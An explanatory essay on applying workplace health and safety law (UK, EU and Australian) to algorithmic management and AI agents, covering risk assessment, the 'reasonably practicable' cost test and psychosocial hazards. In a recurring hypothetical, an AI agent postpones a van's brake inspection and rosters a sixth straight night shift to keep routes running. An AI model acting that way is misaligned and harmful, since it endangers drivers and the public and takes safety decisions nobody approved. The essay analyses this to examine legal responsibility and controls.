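# Workplace health and safety duties as a way to regulate deployed AI

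## What a workplace safety duty is and why it might reach AI

Workplace safety law requires those who run businesses to find and control risks to the people their work affects. It is called occupational health and safety (OHS), occupational safety and health (OSH) or, in Australia, work health and safety (WHS). Its central requirement is the safety duty, a statutory duty to protect people from risks arising from work, which a public regulator enforces. Legislators wrote the main versions of this duty between 1974 and 2011, mostly with factories, building sites and chemicals in mind. Businesses now use artificial intelligence (AI) to run work, and some governments have begun to apply the duty to it. In February 2026 the Parliament of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, expressly extended its safety duty to algorithms and AI, and the EU has included a safety article in its directive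 on platform work.

### From rules about machines to a general duty

British factory law developed one danger at a time. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) describes the result as reactive, fragmented and piecemeal. A typical rule prescribed a safeguard for a specific physical thing; the historian Mike Esbester gives the example of laws that fixed the sizes of guards on particular machines. The rules did not protect people in workplaces they didn't mention, who numbered around five million by 1970.

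In May of that year Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the whole system, and it reported in 1972. The lawyer John Payne reproduced the report for a Queensland parliamentary inquiry in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (2018). The committee counted nine groups of safety statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, and wrote that the system's first defect was "simply that there is too much law". Much of the law was also out of date. The rules still in force included 1902 rules on felt hats, 1903 rules on cutting files by hand, and 1921 rules for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. Neither Parliament nor the civil service could revise the detail as fast as industry changed.

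The law's narrow focus was a bigger problem than its obsolete rules. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents. Only 50 of these, or 19%, came from clear breaches of a regulation. The inspectors thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error. The committee concluded that the law had focused on the physical environment and neglected training, consultation and the influence of "work-systems and organisation" on how people behave. Software that sets shifts and targets is one of these organisational influences.

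The Robens report recommended a single Act that would open with the employer's basic duty to provide a safe working system, including safe premises and equipment, competent staff, and adequate instruction and supervision. The duty would apply whether or not a specific regulation covered the matter. Some legal experts objected that this would only write down what the common law already required. The committee answered that few laymen knew the common law. It also wanted inspectors to have a mandate to look at a workplace as a whole, whereas the old system limited them to the details that specific rules happened to cover.

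The committee paired the general duty with what it called self-regulation. It reasoned that there were too many workplaces for inspectors to visit often, so the main responsibility had to lie with those who create the risks and those who work with them. It wanted prosecution only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that caused or could have caused serious injury. This part of the scheme remains disputed, and History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* records that critics have called the philosophy naive and misconceived.

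Parliament enacted the general duty in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against what can be done, what is known and the cost. Section 3 extends protection to people outside the workforce whom the business may affect. Section 6 adds an upstream duty on those who design, make, import or supply what people use at work. They must test an article, tell buyers how to use it safely, and send revised information if a serious risk later becomes known.

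Elliott and Appleby write in *Legislation and proportionality* that more than 650 people a year died at work in the UK when the Act became law, and fewer than 200 a year by the time they wrote. They credit the Act with part of the fall but say other social and economic trends may also have contributed. Earlier figures support that caution, because the death rate in British factories had already fallen under the old detailed rules, from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. The Robens committee feared, however, that this earlier fall had stalled.

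The European Community adopted its own general duty in the 1989 Framework Directive (89/391/EEC). EUR-Lex publishes the consolidated text as *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989). A directive binds member states, which must then write it into national law, a step known as transposition. Article 5 makes the employer responsible for safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and an employer who hires outside safety experts remains responsible.

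Australia developed a common text later because each state and territory makes its own safety law. In 2011 Safe Work Australia, a national policy body with no enforcement powers, produced model laws that take effect only where a parliament enacts them. According to Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2025), the Commonwealth, New South Wales, Queensland and the two territories brought them into force in January 2012, South Australia and Tasmania a year later, and Western Australia in March 2022. Victoria has not adopted the model laws.

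### The common structure

These laws differ in wording and reach, but they share five parts: a duty holder, an assessment of risk, consultation with workers, inspection, and criminal penalties.

The Framework Directive places the duty on the employer and defines a worker as a person employed by an employer, so its basic definition excludes the self-employed. British law also starts from the employer, but it protects other people whom the business affects. The Australian model laws go further and place the main duty on a "person conducting a business or undertaking" (PCBU), a term that is wider than "employer" and does not depend on a contract of employment.

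The duty holder must identify hazards before they cause harm. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from it. Under the Framework Directive, employers must have an assessment of the risks and follow the principles in Article 6 when acting on it. These include avoiding risks where possible, evaluating those that cannot be avoided, combating risks at source, replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous, and putting measures that protect everyone ahead of those that protect individuals. Employers must also adapt the work to the individual, with a view to alleviating monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate", and develop a prevention policy that covers technology, the organisation of work and social relationships together. The directive, adopted in 1989, therefore already covered the pace and arrangement of work as matters of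 health. Regulators now use the term "psychosocial hazards" for features of how work is designed, managed or socially organised that can cause psychological or physical harm.

Workers have a part in this process. In Britain, recognised unions may appoint safety representatives, whom the employer must consult. Article 6 of the directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on the safety and health consequences of planning and introducing new technologies. Representatives with a specific safety role may also see the risk assessment. If they or the workers think the employer's measures are inadequate, Article 11 lets them appeal to the public authority, and representatives may give their observations to an inspector during a visit. Australian businesses must also consult workers and the health and safety representatives those workers choose from among their colleagues.

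Governments enforce these duties through inspection and punishment. The 1974 reform replaced Britain's several inspectorates with the Health and Safety Executive and, according to the University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50*, gave employers, unions and the state a role in regulation. Breaching the British duties is a crime. The Australian model laws also include offences and powers for inspectors, and the states, the territories and the Commonwealth enforce them separately. The directive leaves penalties to national law but requires member states to ensure "adequate controls and supervision".

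### How the duty differs from negligence

The main safety duty in Australian statutes is the "primary duty of care", which is easy to confuse with the duty of care in negligence law. Negligence is a private claim in which a person who has suffered harm sues for compensation and has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm.

A regulator can enforce a safety duty before anyone is hurt. Suppose a warehouse sets a pace of lifting likely to injure backs. A worker who has been injured may sue in negligence, but an inspector can act sooner, because the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the employer to run a safe system of work so far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is an offence even if no injury follows. The regulator can also act without the worker having to find a lawyer or prove that the pace caused the injury. However,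 the regulator decides whether to act, and a prosecution punishes the company without necessarily compensating anyone.

### Algorithmic management and AI agents

Two uses of AI test the duty. The first is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a human manager. *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* (Pekarek and Healy, 2026) gives the example of warehousing, where scanners and sensors feed AI tools that monitor output and enforce performance standards. A worker collecting goods scans each item, and the software uses the time between scans to measure speed. It compares that speed with a target and can flag a worker who falls behind. Supervisors once made these judgments by walking the floor. The software has only the data it receives, so it may miss a blocked aisle or a limping worker that a supervisor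 could see.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools and other computer systems. A delivery company might give an agent access to its rosters, email and vehicle-maintenance bookings, and tell it to keep every route running through a week of staff shortages. The agent could then postpone a brake inspection that a van is due for, assign a driver a sixth consecutive night shift, and send the message confirming the shift. All three steps help keep the routes running, but the first two endanger the driver and other people on the road.

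At the warehouse, it is usually possible to identify a manager who approved the target, but nobody at the delivery company decided to postpone the brake inspection. Safe Work Australia raised this problem in its 2025 review, calling for work to clarify who is responsible when AI contributes to a safety breach "without direct human intent". It expected the pace and scale of digital change to test the model laws, even though their drafters had framed them as broad principles to accommodate new ways of working. Under the wording of the British and Australian duties, a lack of intent does not obviously excuse the company, because it must ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable and the agent's work is part of its business. It is less clear how much the company must check the agent's actions to meet that standard.

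### The case for the safety route

The argument for regulating deployed AI through safety duties can be set out as five premises. The sections that follow test each of them.

1. AI deployed at work creates risks to health. Pekarek and Healy point to fatigue, stress and unsafe pacing where digital systems intensify work, make schedules unpredictable or penalise workers automatically. Safe Work Australia adds surveillance, the loss of skilled tasks, biased algorithms and heavier mental demands. It also sees gains, since machines can take over dangerous tasks and sensors can warn of danger sooner.

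2. The safety duty covers those risks. A general duty does not need a rule that names the technology. Safe Work Australia takes this view in guidance that Thomsons' *AI at work* dates to 23 July 2026: businesses must identify how the AI they use might affect health and safety, and must then remove or reduce the risks, psychosocial as well as physical, to the extent that is reasonably practicable.

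3. The duty falls on someone able to control the risks. The deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its operations, chooses the system, sets its targets and can switch it off. Where the cause lies in the design, upstream duties may reach the developer, the organisation that built it. Safe Work Australia's guidance holds that designers of AI must identify hazards, control risks and pass on adequate information to the businesses that use their products.

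4. Inspectors and workers can detect and correct breaches. A single worker can seldom find out why a system allocates work as it does, as Pekarek and Healy observe, and may struggle to prove that it causes harm. Safety law gives inspectors and worker representatives powers to ask on that worker's behalf. In New South Wales those powers now include access to digital systems for union officials with safety entry permits, where they suspect a breach.

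5. AI-specific statutes do this later or less well. When Safe Work Australia published its discussion paper in September 2025, the Australian government was still exploring mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, while general safety duties had bound businesses in most of the country for over a decade. Being first is only part of this premise. Safety law would also have to protect people at work at least as well as a statute written for AI, and without that the case is for using both.

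## What "reasonably practicable" requires and how a risk assessment works

The main duties in British and Australian safety law apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", and those words decide how much a business must do about software that endangers its workers. Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Bill* (2025) contains the current Australian definition. Section 17 requires a duty holder to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable and, where it cannot, to minimise them to the same standard. Section 18 defines that standard as what the duty holder can reasonably do, or could have done at the time in question, after weighing all relevant matters. It names five, and Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline—Model Work Health and Safety Act* explains how to apply them:

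1. **Likelihood.** The more likely the harm, the more the business must do.
2. **Degree of harm.** A risk of death calls for more than a risk of minor strains.
3. **Knowledge.** This covers what the business knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of controlling it. Safety lawyers call it the state of knowledge. The yardstick is a reasonable person in the same position, for example someone in the same industry.
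4. **Available and suitable controls.** Equipment is available if someone sells it or could make it, and a change to a work process is available if it is feasible. A control is suitable if it works, is practical in that workplace and does not bring new and higher risks.
5. **Cost.** The business may consider cost only after it has assessed the risk and the ways of reducing it. It must then ask whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

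Cost includes lost productivity as well as the price of equipment, but the business must subtract what it saves through fewer injuries and lower staff turnover. Its ability to pay does not count. According to the guideline, a company that cannot afford a control should stop the activity unless the cost is clearly out of proportion to the risk. Safe Work Australia thinks cost would hardly ever justify leaving out a suitable measure where death or serious injury is at least moderately likely.

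### Where the cost rule comes from

The phrase "gross disproportion" comes from an English case about coal mines, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, the passages that miners used to move about underground. An owner who breached this duty could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable (CASCAIDr's case summary, 2017).

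Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner was excused only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

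Asquith made gross disproportion the whole test, but in section 18 it is only part of one of five factors. A business could therefore argue that a smaller disproportion should count too. The guideline, however, stays close to *Edwards*. It lets a business reject a more protective option because of cost only where the cost is high and the harm is either unlikely or slight.

### The stricter wording in Europe

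*Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), the EU's Framework Directive, places an unqualified duty on employers to ensure safety and health at work and does not use the phrase "reasonably practicable". Its preamble states that this aim "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". Article 5(4) allows member states to limit an employer's responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, or for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided.

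The European Commission believed that the British formula broke this rule and took the United Kingdom to court in 2005. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out both arguments. The Commission argued that an employer was responsible for any harmful event at work unless Article 5(4) applied. It pointed out that the directive's drafters had rejected a British and Irish request to include the words "reasonably practicable". But it accepted that employers did not have to provide a risk-free workplace, and that some risks were too small to need any measure.

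The United Kingdom replied that the directive required employers to take the preventive steps set out in Articles 6 to 12 and did not make them liable for every accident. It added that British courts ignored an employer's finances and excused only employers who could show that the burden of preventing a risk was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The Court dismissed the action. It held that the directive does not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording reduced the employer's duty. Because the Commission lost for lack of proof, the judgment does not fully endorse weighing cost against safety. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, read the judgment as turning a duty to achieve a result into a duty to take particular measures. Stewart also doubted that the dispute mattered much in practice, because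 the defence hardly ever succeeded in prosecutions under the main British duty. Ireland kept the phrase "reasonably practicable" but redefined it to match the exceptions in the directive.

So for an employer in the EU, the specific duties in Article 6 matter more than any general weighing of cost. These include duties on predetermined work rates and on consultation over new technology.

### The steps of a risk assessment

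A business works out what "reasonably practicable" requires of it through a risk assessment and the decisions that follow. In its July 2026 guidance on AI, Safe Work Australia applies the same four steps as for any other hazard: identify the hazards, assess the risks, control them, and review the controls. The business must consult workers and their representatives throughout. Safe Work Australia says this consultation must begin before the business introduces a technology that may affect health and safety. It also says the business must consult any other business that has a duty over the same matter.

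The first step is to look for ways the system could hurt someone. The guidance lists many examples, including algorithms that press workers to finish jobs faster, software that allocates work without regard to breaks, and robots that move unexpectedly and hit people. Many others are psychosocial hazards, such as close monitoring and unfair automated decisions. Some hazards are easy to miss because the technology looks like an improvement. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) warns that a business may rely so heavily on fatigue-detection software that it ignores workers' own signs of tiredness. It also notes that workers may have to answer for AI decisions they cannot control or explain.

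The business next estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Cebulla, Knight, Szpak and colleagues developed a tool for this, the AI WHS Scorecard, described in *Ethical Use of AI in the Workplace*. At each stage of planning, developing and using an AI system, the business rates the possible consequences for its workers and for its core service on a five-point scale. It then combines these ratings with a rating of likelihood to get a level of risk from low to high. Safety inspectors and companies that were using or planning to use AI commented on the tool. The researchers concluded that it made managers more alert to these risks, but they did not measure whether it reduced injuries.

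The third step follows the hierarchy of controls, which ranks protections from most to least reliable. The business must first try to eliminate the risk. If it cannot, it must minimise the risk by substituting something less dangerous, isolating people from the hazard, or using engineering controls such as machine guards. It then uses administrative controls, such as training and written procedures, to reduce any remaining risk, and personal protective equipment comes last. The measures at the top are more reliable because they depend less on people remembering to do the right thing.

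The guideline illustrates this with a metal press on which workers change heavy dies by hand. The company could fit guards and lifting aids to the old press, but it buys a more expensive machine that changes the dies automatically. Safe Work Australia considers the extra cost unlikely to be grossly disproportionate to the risk of amputation and crush injuries.

Finally, the business must check that its controls work. Under the AI guidance it must review them regularly, and also in these cases:

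- a control is not reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable
- the business is about to make a change, "such as a software update", that is likely to bring risks the control may not handle
- someone identifies a new hazard or risk
- consultation shows that a review is necessary
- a health and safety representative reasonably believes that one of these has happened without an adequate review, and asks for one

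### A worked example: the warehouse

Suppose a warehouse employs 200 pickers, who collect goods from the shelves. All the figures for this warehouse are invented. Each picker works 1,600 hours a year, for a total of 320,000 hours. Software sets every picker a target of 150 items an hour and flags anyone who falls behind.

Eight pickers a year suffer a back or shoulder injury that keeps them off work for at least a week, and some never fully recover. Each picker therefore has a 4% chance of such an injury in a year, and the warehouse has 25 injuries per million hours worked. For a rough comparison with real data, Safe Work Australia counted 6.6 serious compensation claims per million hours across all Australian industries in 2022–23.

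The company talks to the pickers and compares injury reports with scanner records. Most injuries happen on shifts with many heavy items, when pickers skip the lifting aids to keep up with the target. The company then considers three controls. Each injury costs it $20,000 in sick pay, temporary staff and insurance, so it subtracts that amount from the cost of a control for every injury the control would prevent.

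| Control | Cost per year | Injuries prevented per year | Saving | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Remove individual targets and flags, and hire 12 more pickers to maintain output | $900,000 | 5 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| B. Cap the target at a tested safe pace, adjust it for heavy items, let pickers pause the clock, and hire 4 more pickers | $340,000 | 4 | $80,000 | $260,000 |
| C. Train pickers in safe lifting | $20,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

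The company can't satisfy section 18 by doing nothing or by providing only training. Doing nothing would be best for its accounts, because each control costs more than it saves. Training is the cheapest way to prevent an injury, at a net $20,000 each, compared with $65,000 for the capped target and $160,000 for removing targets. But training alone would leave seven or eight injuries a year when the company has a feasible way to halve the number. Under the guideline, a business can't choose a less protective option simply because it is cheap.

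The case for the capped target is clear. The injuries are frequent and sometimes permanent, and $65,000 is hard to describe as grossly disproportionate to preventing one of them. The company must adopt at least control B, and add the training to deal with some of the remaining risk, even in a bad financial year.

Control A is harder to judge. It eliminates the machine-set pace, so the company has to consider it first and needs a good reason to reject it. Compared with B, it prevents one more injury a year for an extra $540,000. The company could argue that the extra cost is grossly disproportionate, but a court might disagree, since four serious injuries a year would remain under B. Section 18 sets no ratio at which a cost becomes excessive and no dollar value for a back injury. The company would also have to consider options in between, such as a lower cap.

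### Applying the test to systems that change

The warehouse calculation assumes that the software keeps behaving the same way. Suppose the supplier releases a new version that no longer adjusts the target for heavy items. The guidance requires the company to review its controls before such an update. This rule is useful because updates can change how people work and, as Safe Work Australia also warns, accidentally disable sensors or alarms. But the company can follow it only if it hears about the update in time and can tell what will change. A supplier that runs the software on its own servers may be able to alter it overnight.

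The company could require advance notice of updates in its contract, try out new versions on a few volunteers, and compare pick rates before and after each change. It could not leave updates entirely to the supplier, because section 16 of the model Act requires each duty holder to act to the extent that it can influence and control the matter. A contract that purports to give that control away does not reduce the duty.

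AI agents can behave differently from one day to the next without any update, which makes the order of controls especially important. The delivery company's agent postponed a brake inspection to keep a van on the road. The company could instruct the agent never to do this again, but it would then depend on the agent following the instruction every time. It could have a dispatcher approve each change, but a busy dispatcher may approve changes without reading them. If it removes the agent's access to maintenance bookings, the agent cannot postpone an inspection. Removing access is the closest of the three to elimination and costs little, so the company would need a strong reason not to do it.

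Designers have their own duty to pass on information about risks, but a secretive supplier may still give a business little more than a sales brochure. The third factor in section 18 covers what the business ought to know as well as what it does know, so it cannot rely on the brochure alone. Under the guideline, it should also learn from its workers, past incidents, technical standards and published research. The warehouse can find out that its targets are too high without seeing any code, because its scanners record the pace and its pickers can describe the strain. It would have much more trouble discovering a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. If a reasonable business could not have known about the fault, section 18 gives workers little protection against it.

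Knowledge about AI risks is still developing, and the standard rises with it. A business that bought rostering software in 2018 could more plausibly say it had not thought of an algorithm as a hazard. That excuse has been much weaker since July 2026, when Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, named algorithmic pressure to work faster as a source of risk. Less is known about solutions. Safe Work Australia suggests letting workers alter their pace, using rostering software that warns of fatigue, and auditing systems under human oversight, but it does not give a safe pick rate or say how often to audit. Cebulla and colleagues found that the organisations they consulted wanted to manage these risks but lacked the resources.

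### The objection that the duty is too vague

A warehouse manager cannot tell from section 18 whether a rate of 150 items an hour is lawful. Inspectors could disagree, and so could courts, yet failing to meet the duty is a crime. Businesses have complained in general terms about this kind of uncertainty. In the consultation on the model laws that opened in September 2025, Safe Work Australia heard that businesses wanted rules that were easy to understand and based on their industry.

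Defenders of the general duty answer that codes of practice supply the detail. Australia has 27 model codes, which explain how to control particular hazards. They are not strictly binding under the model Act, but a court may use an approved code as evidence of what people knew about a risk and of what was reasonably practicable. From 1 July 2026, however, businesses in New South Wales must follow the codes unless they can show that they meet an equal or higher standard, according to the safety consultancy Action OHS's *WHS regulatory updates Australia January 2026* (2026).

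The other part of the defence is that a general duty does not need amending each time a new technology arrives. *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, says that businesses' obligations over digital systems in New South Wales had always been part of their general duty. The Robens committee had found that detailed rules, by contrast, were precise but soon out of date.

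The two replies are not equally strong for AI. The general duty already applies to it, but there is no AI-specific code yet. Safe Work Australia's AI guidance refers businesses to its general codes on managing risks and on psychosocial hazards. A federal parliamentary inquiry has recommended a code of practice aimed at AI, as the union website OHS Reps reported in *AI and the Future of Work*. Without such a code, the warehouse has a method for finding the answer but no published figure to check it against.

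The law firm HSF Kramer reports in *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations* that unions and industry disagree about whether the model laws need additional safeguards for AI. Safe Work Australia released the results of its review of those laws in October 2026. The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the results in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), and said that the review calls for a national AI strategy covering surveillance, work allocation and work intensity. A strategy could lead to a code, but it would not itself set out what a manager should do.

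### What directors and senior managers must do

The duty to control risks falls on the business, but section 27 of the model Act also places a personal duty on its officers, broadly its directors and most senior decision-makers. They must exercise due diligence to ensure that the business complies. This means taking reasonable steps to:

- keep their knowledge of health and safety up to date
- understand what the business does and the hazards that come with it
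- ensure that the business has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control risks
- ensure that it receives information about incidents and hazards, and responds in time
- ensure that it has, and follows, processes for meeting its legal duties, such as consulting workers
- verify that these resources and processes exist and that people use them

A director of the warehouse company does not need to understand the software's code, but should know how many pickers get hurt, who decides whether an update needs a review, and that the software sets the pace of work. The duty to verify also means that the director cannot rely only on assurances from a supplier or manager. The director might ask to see the last review and check whether the company made the recommended changes.

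A court can convict an officer even if it has not convicted the business. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is higher if the breach exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. An officer who exposes someone to that risk through gross negligence or recklessness, without a reasonable excuse, faces up to ten years in prison.

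## Psychosocial hazards and the harms a safety duty covers

The warehouse calculation counted only back and shoulder injuries. The same pickers might also lose sleep over their targets or dread a shift in which software times every pause. Australian safety duties cover these effects because the statutes define "health" to include psychological health. But people also object to workplace AI over privacy, unequal treatment and low pay, and a duty to protect health covers only some of those complaints.

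### The legal definition

The Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Managing Psychosocial Risk and Other Measures) Regulations* (2023) brought the definition from Australia's model regulations into Commonwealth law. Under regulation 55A, a psychosocial hazard must arise from, or relate to, at least one of the following:

- the design or management of work
- a work environment
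- plant at a workplace, which means machinery, equipment and tools
- workplace interactions or behaviours

A psychosocial hazard must also be something that "may cause psychological harm", whether or not it may cause physical harm too. A psychosocial risk is a risk to anyone's health or safety that comes from such a hazard.

The definition includes the word "may", so a hazard can exist before anyone falls ill. The resulting injury can also be physical. The Australian Government's *Managing Psychosocial Hazards at Work Code of Practice 2024* (2024) lists muscle and joint injuries, chronic disease and fatigue-related accidents alongside anxiety, depression and sleep disorders. The definition does not require physical contact, so both a rostering program and a supervisor who shouts can qualify as hazards.

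Regulation 55D limits how far this goes in practice, because a business choosing its controls must consider how long, how often and how severely people are exposed, and how different hazards combine. The code adds that some of its examples create a risk only when they are severe or combined with others. For example, one late roster change is unlikely to harm anyone, but nightly changes for a year could.

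### The job demand-control model

Much of the thinking behind these rules comes from the job demand-control model, which the American sociologist Robert Karasek published in 1979 using surveys of workers in Sweden and the United States. Karasek described jobs along two dimensions. Demands are how much work there is, how fast people must do it and whether its requirements conflict. Control, or "decision latitude", is how far workers can decide how to do the job and use their skills in it. Together they give four kinds of job:

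| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High strain | Active |
| **Low demands** | Passive | Low strain |

Karasek expected high-strain jobs to do the most damage. Heavy demands put a person on alert. A worker with control can use that energy to deal with the problem, perhaps by changing the order of tasks, and then rest, while a worker without control stays on alert. In the 1980s other researchers added support from colleagues and managers to his model.

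Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes reviewed twenty years of research on the model in 1999. They found good support for the link between high-strain jobs and poor wellbeing, but mixed evidence that control protects people from the effects of high demands. Comcare, the Commonwealth's safety regulator, accepts both ideas. Its *About psychosocial hazards* describes high demands combined with low control and low support as likely to be very hazardous, and its *Low job control* explains that people who control their hours can take a break after a demanding task. If control doesn't reliably offset heavy demands, letting the warehouse's pickers pause the clock can't replace a lower target.

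### How software becomes a hazard without touching anyone

The Commonwealth code lists 17 common hazards, several of which describe things management software does. It gives "machine or computer paced" work as an example of low job control. The matching control measure is to design the process so that workers can alter the pace, change tasks or pause. In New South Wales, SafeWork NSW's *Code of Practice* treats unachievable deadlines and unpredictable shifts as forms of overload.

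Software that monitors workers can fall under "intrusive surveillance", which the Commonwealth code lists as a separate hazard. Its examples include excessive monitoring of tasks or breaks, and using GPS to follow workers in company vehicles. The code distinguishes tracking for work performance from tracking for safety, so whether a GPS device in a van is an example of the hazard depends on what the employer does with the data. That use can change, and the Victorian Trades Hall Council's *Digital Work Systems Tool*, a guide for health and safety representatives, warns about monitoring that an employer introduces for training and later uses for discipline.

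Automated discipline comes under "poor organisational justice", which includes penalising workers for things outside their control. The Trades Hall guide quotes Ustav Bhattarai, a rideshare driver who told a parliamentary inquiry that the app warns drivers delayed by traffic and threatens to deactivate them if they don't speed up. Such threats could injure someone by making the driver anxious or by causing a crash.

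One program can create several hazards at once. The warehouse software raises the demands on pickers, takes away their control over pace, records each pause and flags people for delays that a blocked aisle caused. Under regulation 55D the company has to consider these effects together, even if each seems tolerable alone. The AI agent at the delivery company created a simpler hazard when it assigned a sixth consecutive night shift. The code's suggested controls for fatigue include limits on the number of consecutive shifts and night shifts, which the company could build into the rostering system so that the agent cannot change them.

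### How the rules differ

Australian governments define psychosocial hazards in mostly the same way but have disagreed about how businesses must control them. The model regulations, as first drafted, exempted psychosocial risks from the hierarchy of controls. A business still had to eliminate a risk where it reasonably could, but if it couldn't, it could choose how to minimise the risk without trying the most reliable measures first. Queensland and the Commonwealth removed the exemption, according to JD Supra's *It's not all hard hats and high vis*.

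Under the NSW Government's *Work Health and Safety Amendment Regulation 2022* (2022), New South Wales businesses could respond to psychosocial risks with training or coping strategies without first considering whether to redesign the work. Since 22 August 2025, they have had to consider redesign first. McCartney and Knowles (2025) conclude in *Work Health and Safety Regulation 2025 (NSW)* that written policies and employee assistance programs, which usually offer counselling, are not enough. For example, a call centre that cannot reasonably do without software that scores its calls could previously go straight to offering staff counselling. It must now first consider changing the system, such as by scoring teams instead of individuals.

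Victoria's own psychological health regulations took effect on 1 December 2025. WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions* defines a psychosocial hazard as any factor in the design, systems, management or carrying out of work, or in personal or work-related interactions, that may cause an employee "negative psychological responses that create a risk" to health or safety. An employer that cannot eliminate the risk must change the work, the equipment or the workplace. It may rely on training alone only if no other control is reasonably practicable, and training must not be the main control when combined with others. It must also review its controls before any change to a system of work that is likely to alter the risks, which would include many software updates.

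The Victorian government left mandatory reporting and compulsory prevention plans out of its final regulations (Park, 2025, *Victoria*). Its list of 15 example hazards, which the law firm Maddocks reproduces, also lacks separate entries for surveillance, fatigue and job insecurity. These missing entries matter less than they appear to, because the list is not exhaustive and WorkSafe Victoria gives excessive monitoring as an example of low job control. Still, a worker representative may find it easier to raise a hazard that has its own entry.

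Outside Australia, many companies use ISO 45003, a voluntary guidance standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021. No inspector can prosecute a company for ignoring it. It sorts psychosocial hazards into three groups: how work is organised, social factors, and the environment, equipment and hazardous tasks. Its examples include machine pacing and a lack of influence over the speed of work.

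In the EU, psychosocial risks fall under the general duty in the Framework Directive, since no directive is devoted to them as a whole. In *Commission v Italy* (2001), the European Court of Justice held that employers must assess all risks, and that these risks change as working conditions and research develop. National laws add different amounts of detail. Germany amended its safety statute in 2013 to name mental strain among the things a risk assessment must cover. Belgium defines psychosocial risks at length, but includes only conditions that the employer can influence and that objectively involve a danger. Swedish rules, which first took effect in 2016, require employers to give workers resources that match the demands of their work.

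| Rules | Legal force | What they cover | How they rank controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian model regulations, as first drafted | Binding only where a government adopts them | Hazards that may cause psychological harm | Eliminate the risk, otherwise minimise it in any suitable way |
| New South Wales, since August 2025 | Binding | The same hazards | Full hierarchy of controls |
| Victoria, since December 2025 | Binding | Factors that may cause a negative psychological response and so a risk to health | Change the work first; training cannot be the main control |
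| ISO 45003 | Voluntary | Hazards of a psychosocial nature | Changes to the organisation first, then training, then rehabilitation |
| EU Framework Directive | Binding through national law | All risks related to work | Combat risks at source; protect everyone before individuals |

### Where health risks end and other wrongs begin

Inspectors could use the definition to sort complaints about workplace AI. For each practice, they would need to know whether it could cause psychological or physical harm, given how often it occurs and how severe it is.

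Intrusive monitoring is the easiest hazard to bring within the duty. Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) reports evidence from the Australian Workers' Union that some employees at a distribution centre that used a productivity monitoring tool had panic attacks before work. This is a union's account of one workplace, but panic attacks are clearly a health problem.

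The duty is much weaker against monitoring that workers don't notice. People who don't know that software reads their messages can't feel stress about it, at least until their employer acts on what it finds, though the employer may already have invaded their privacy. In a March 2026 poll of more than 2,000 Australians, 43% knew that some employers used monitoring technology, but only 9% knew that their own workplace did, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance*.

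Discriminatory allocation is only partly a health matter. The Commonwealth code lists discriminatory or unfair shift allocation under poor organisational justice, and LegalVision's *NSW WHS Laws* includes discriminatory decisions by biased AI among the risks that the 2026 New South Wales Act covers. A system might give older drivers fewer daytime runs. If they work a long series of nights instead, their fatigue brings the roster within the duty, whatever caused the bias. If they only lose a few dollars a week and never find out why, the risk to their health may be very small. Discrimination law fits that case better, because unequal treatment can be unlawful even if it doesn't affect health.

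Low pay is less clearly a psychosocial hazard. The Commonwealth code covers "unfair, biased, opaque, or inequitable distribution of recognition and rewards", but most of its examples are about credit, feedback and training. It does not list low wages as a hazard, whereas ISO 45003 mentions low-paid employment. Including pay has some theoretical support, since the sociologist Johannes Siegrist argued in the 1990s that high effort for little reward, in money, esteem or security, causes stress and illness.

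A pay formula is most clearly a safety matter when it rewards dangerous behavior. A bonus for fast deliveries gives couriers a reason to run red lights, and a regulator could treat the bonus as part of an unsafe system of work. Pay that changes unpredictably might also cause serious anxiety about rent or food. But if an app openly pays everyone too little, the usual remedy is a minimum wage, which a safety inspector has no power to set.

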